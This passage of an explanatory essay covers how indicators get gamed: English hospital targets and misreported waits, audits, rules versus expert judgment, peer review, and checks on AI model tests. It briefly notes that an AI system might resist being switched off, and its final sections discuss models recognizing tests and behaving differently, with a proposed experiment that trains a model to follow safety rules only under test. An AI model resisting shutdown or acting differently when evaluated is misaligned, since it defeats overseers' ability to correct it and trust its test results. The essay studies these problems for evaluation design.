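Neth also suggests pursuing the best available proxy, stopping when life seems to be getting worse, and then looking for a better proxy. In his example with happiness and beauty, people who stopped at the right moment would have a total of about 6.6, almost the best possible. This requires much less knowledge, because they need only a sense of whether things are improving. But that sense can be wrong. A town might abandon a good bus scheme because it blames the scheme for the effects of a factory closing that year. People must also be able to stop, but a law may oblige officials to keep pursuing a target,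 and Neth notes that an AI system might resist being switched off.

### Hospital targets in England

In 2001 the English health service began to give each hospital trust a single rating of zero to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers whose trusts did badly risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes dramatic improvements in the official figures. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 per cent did. In March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for planned hospital treatment. The share was 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

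Some of the reported improvement was not real. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96 per cent of A&E patients left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had. Investigators found evidence that a third of ambulance services had altered recorded response times to meet an eight-minute target. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours.

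Care outside the targets suffered too. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The star ratings also had no relationship with the quality of adult intensive care, so combining 50 kinds of targets still left out a vital part of care.

Despite these cases, later evidence suggests that the four-hour target did more good than harm. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, find that the target shortened affected patients' time in A&E by 21 minutes and reduced mortality. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), from the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), summarizes an earlier version of the study, which covered 2011 to 2013. More than 10 per cent of patients left A&E in the last ten minutes before the limit.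 Hospitals also admitted 12 per cent more patients, some of them probably just to meet the target. Yet the share of affected patients who died within a year fell from 9 to 8.7 per cent, which implies about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

The researchers attribute this to faster treatment. Mortality fell most among patients with urgent conditions such as sepsis and stroke, and did not fall among patients with several kinds of cancer, for whom a few hours matter less. The estimates depend on a model of how long people would have waited without the target, but this pattern makes them more credible. A target can evidently save lives even when staff game it.

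A four-hour target gives hospitals no reason to hurry once a patient has waited longer than that, because waits of five and twelve hours count as the same failure. England has not met its standard of 95 per cent of A&E patients waiting no more than four hours since 2013–14. In September 2026 the National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for* reported that the share of patients waiting 12 hours or more had tripled since before the pandemic. Full wards may explain much of this, but a target that also counted the hours beyond four would give hospitals a reason to attend to these patients.

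### Making indicators harder to game

Minimum standards can protect some goods while an organization pursues others. A hospital might earn a bonus for shorter waits only if infections stay below a set rate and follow-up appointments happen on time. This reduces the pressure to maximize any one number, but people tend to settle at the minimum. Manheim gives the example of a cap on airline crews' working hours. Airlines had to track those hours and began to schedule crews as close to the cap as they could.

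People can't easily game an indicator they don't know about. An education ministry could test students on a different part of the syllabus each year and announce which part only on exam day. Manheim warns that secrecy becomes less effective as people see who gets rewarded, that hidden rules seem unfair, and that officials may leak them. Drawing indicators at random from a published list meets some of these objections. Bevan and Hood compare this approach to a lottery, whose rules can be public although nobody knows the winning numbers in advance.

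Random audits deter false figures. If altering a record is worth £100 to a manager, and auditors check 5 per cent of records, the penalty must exceed £2,000 (£100/0.05) to deter it. In 2002 auditors made spot checks at 41 English hospital trusts. They found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood complain that nobody audited the figures systematically, and add that a cynic might think ministers preferred not to look.

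Auditing records won't reveal harm that nobody recorded. Bevan and Hood therefore recommend unannounced visits as well. They cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors almost always get a useful tip from a member of staff.

### Simple rules and expert predictions

Visits depend on the inspector's judgment, and experts' judgment has a poor record at prediction. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts with statistical rules on questions such as who would do well academically or violate parole. The rules consistently did better, according to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) analysed many more studies of health and behaviour and found that rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Rules did substantially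 better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in only 6 to 16 per cent. The advantage held however experienced the experts were.

A useful rule can be as simple as adding up an employer's ratings of each applicant's interview, test and sample of work. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared such rules with the overall impressions of people who had at least as much information. The rules improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50 per cent.

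Kuncel and colleagues attribute much of the difference to inconsistency. A manager may excuse one applicant's low test score because of a charming interview, then reject another applicant for the same score. A formula that uses the manager's usual weights tends to predict better than the manager, because it applies them every time.

Recent evidence is more mixed. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, combined 31 studies and found that tools still predicted reoffending better than unaided judgment. But in medicine, Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, found that doctors ranked patients by risk about as well as statistical models did. Of 124 comparisons, 35 favoured doctors, 31 favoured models and 58 showed no significant difference.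 Models gave more accurate probabilities in the four studies that compared this. Nearly all the studies in the medical review had a high risk of bias, so the review weakens the case for rules but does not overturn it.

### Why research assessment relies on peer review

Reformers of research assessment have moved towards expert judgment. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which editors and publishers began drafting in 2012, asks institutions not to judge papers or researchers by the citation rates of journals. The first of the Leiden Manifesto's ten principles, published in 2015, is that numbers should support expert assessment. In the United Kingdom's Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels grade universities' research, and their grades help determine how the government divides about £2 billion a year.

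Experts often disagree. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two separate committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26 per cent. Since each accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 35 per cent. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23 per cent.

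In a 2018 study by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, 43 reviewers scored 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and showed essentially no agreement. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, though, and reviewers find it harder to agree on small differences between good proposals. Journal reviewers do little better. Lutz Bornmann and colleagues analyzed 48 studies in 2010 and found an average kappa of 0.17, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

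The arguments for rules and for peer review can both be right, because they concern different tasks. A statistician can test a rule for predicting death or reoffending against what later happens, and adjust it until it works. No later event shows how good a paper was. A rule could predict how often other researchers will cite a paper, but reformers doubt that citations measure quality.

Researchers also change their behaviour in response to metrics, whereas a patient's blood pressure doesn't rise because a formula uses it. A scientist whose department counts papers can split one study into three. Alberto Baccini and colleagues found in 2019 that Italian scientists began to cite themselves and one another unusually often after a 2010 reform tied promotion to citation measures. Peer review doesn't stop all such behaviour. British universities, for example, have hired productive researchers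 shortly before REF deadlines. But inflating a count of papers is easier than convincing a careful reader that a weak paper is good.

*A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* stresses that the studies of prediction compare ways of *combining* information. Experts still have to choose what goes into the rule that combines it, and this can include their own ratings. Peer reviewers contribute mainly by reading the paper, which no citation count can replace. It therefore makes sense to have reviewers score originality, rigour and importance separately, then combine the scores by a fixed rule. Adding reviewers would also help, but it would not correct prejudices they share.

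All this reading is expensive. One official estimate put the cost of the 2021 REF at £471 million. Using Italian data, Vincent Traag and colleagues found that in some fields, citation metrics matched reviewers' judgments of whole institutions as closely as two reviewers' judgments matched each other. A government could save money by using metrics in those fields, but the rise in citations among Italian scientists suggests that the metrics would then become less informative.

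### Checking the tests of AI models

Tests of AI models are even more exposed to this problem than citation counts, because developers can train models to do well on them. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that replacing old tests with harder ones will not be enough. Test questions have leaked into training data, as OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4. Models can also recognize when someone is testing them. The essay compares this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, but an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

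Gasser and colleagues want oversight bodies whose main job is to check the tests rather than the models. These bodies would watch for four warning signs:

- Scores on a test suddenly approach the maximum.
- The best models' scores become almost identical.
- Scores rise but results in real use do not.
- Test material turns up in training data.

Every major test would also expire on a fixed date unless reviewers showed that it still measured what it should. When a test failed, the body would ask which assumptions had made it look adequate, instead of just ordering a new one. It would use several measures without merging them into one score, and several evaluators with different incentives. The Hubble Space Telescope shows why a second evaluator matters. It went into orbit in 1990 with a misshapen mirror because the instrument used to check it was faulty and nobody had made an effective independent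 check.

The essay goes too far in treating the decay of every measure as inevitable. Britain's equation for the narrower definition of money, for example, kept working. Most of the warning signs are also ambiguous. Scores, for instance, can approach the maximum because models have become excellent. The comparison with real use is the most informative sign but also the hardest to get. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release was still underdeveloped.

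Data from real use could also help show whether a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 10 of 10,000 test conversations and 50 of 10,000 real ones. The difference is too large to be chance, but the real requests may have been harder. To check, evaluators could give the model those same requests in the test setting. If it broke the rule much less often than it had in real use, it would probably be responding to signs of a test. This method works only for fairly common failures, because a harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations would almost never appear in a sample of 10,000.

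Gasser and colleagues don't say who would pay for such a body. Developers could fund it through a levy, as British financial firms fund the Financial Conduct Authority, but they should not choose their own evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. Public money would avoid that conflict of interest, but a legislature under pressure from the industry could cut the budget. A levy fixed by law, regardless of the evaluation results, seems the safest choice.

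The essay also doesn't specify what would show that the proposal works. Researchers could test the body on problems with known answers. For example, they could secretly train models on the answers to 20 out of 100 tests, then ask the body which tests had become unreliable. If it named 25 tests, including 15 of the 20, it would have caught three-quarters of the leaks and raised 10 false alarms. Researchers could also train a model to follow safety rules only when it detects signs of a test, and check whether the body notices. If the body did no better than someone who always distrusted the oldest tests, there would be little reason to fund it.
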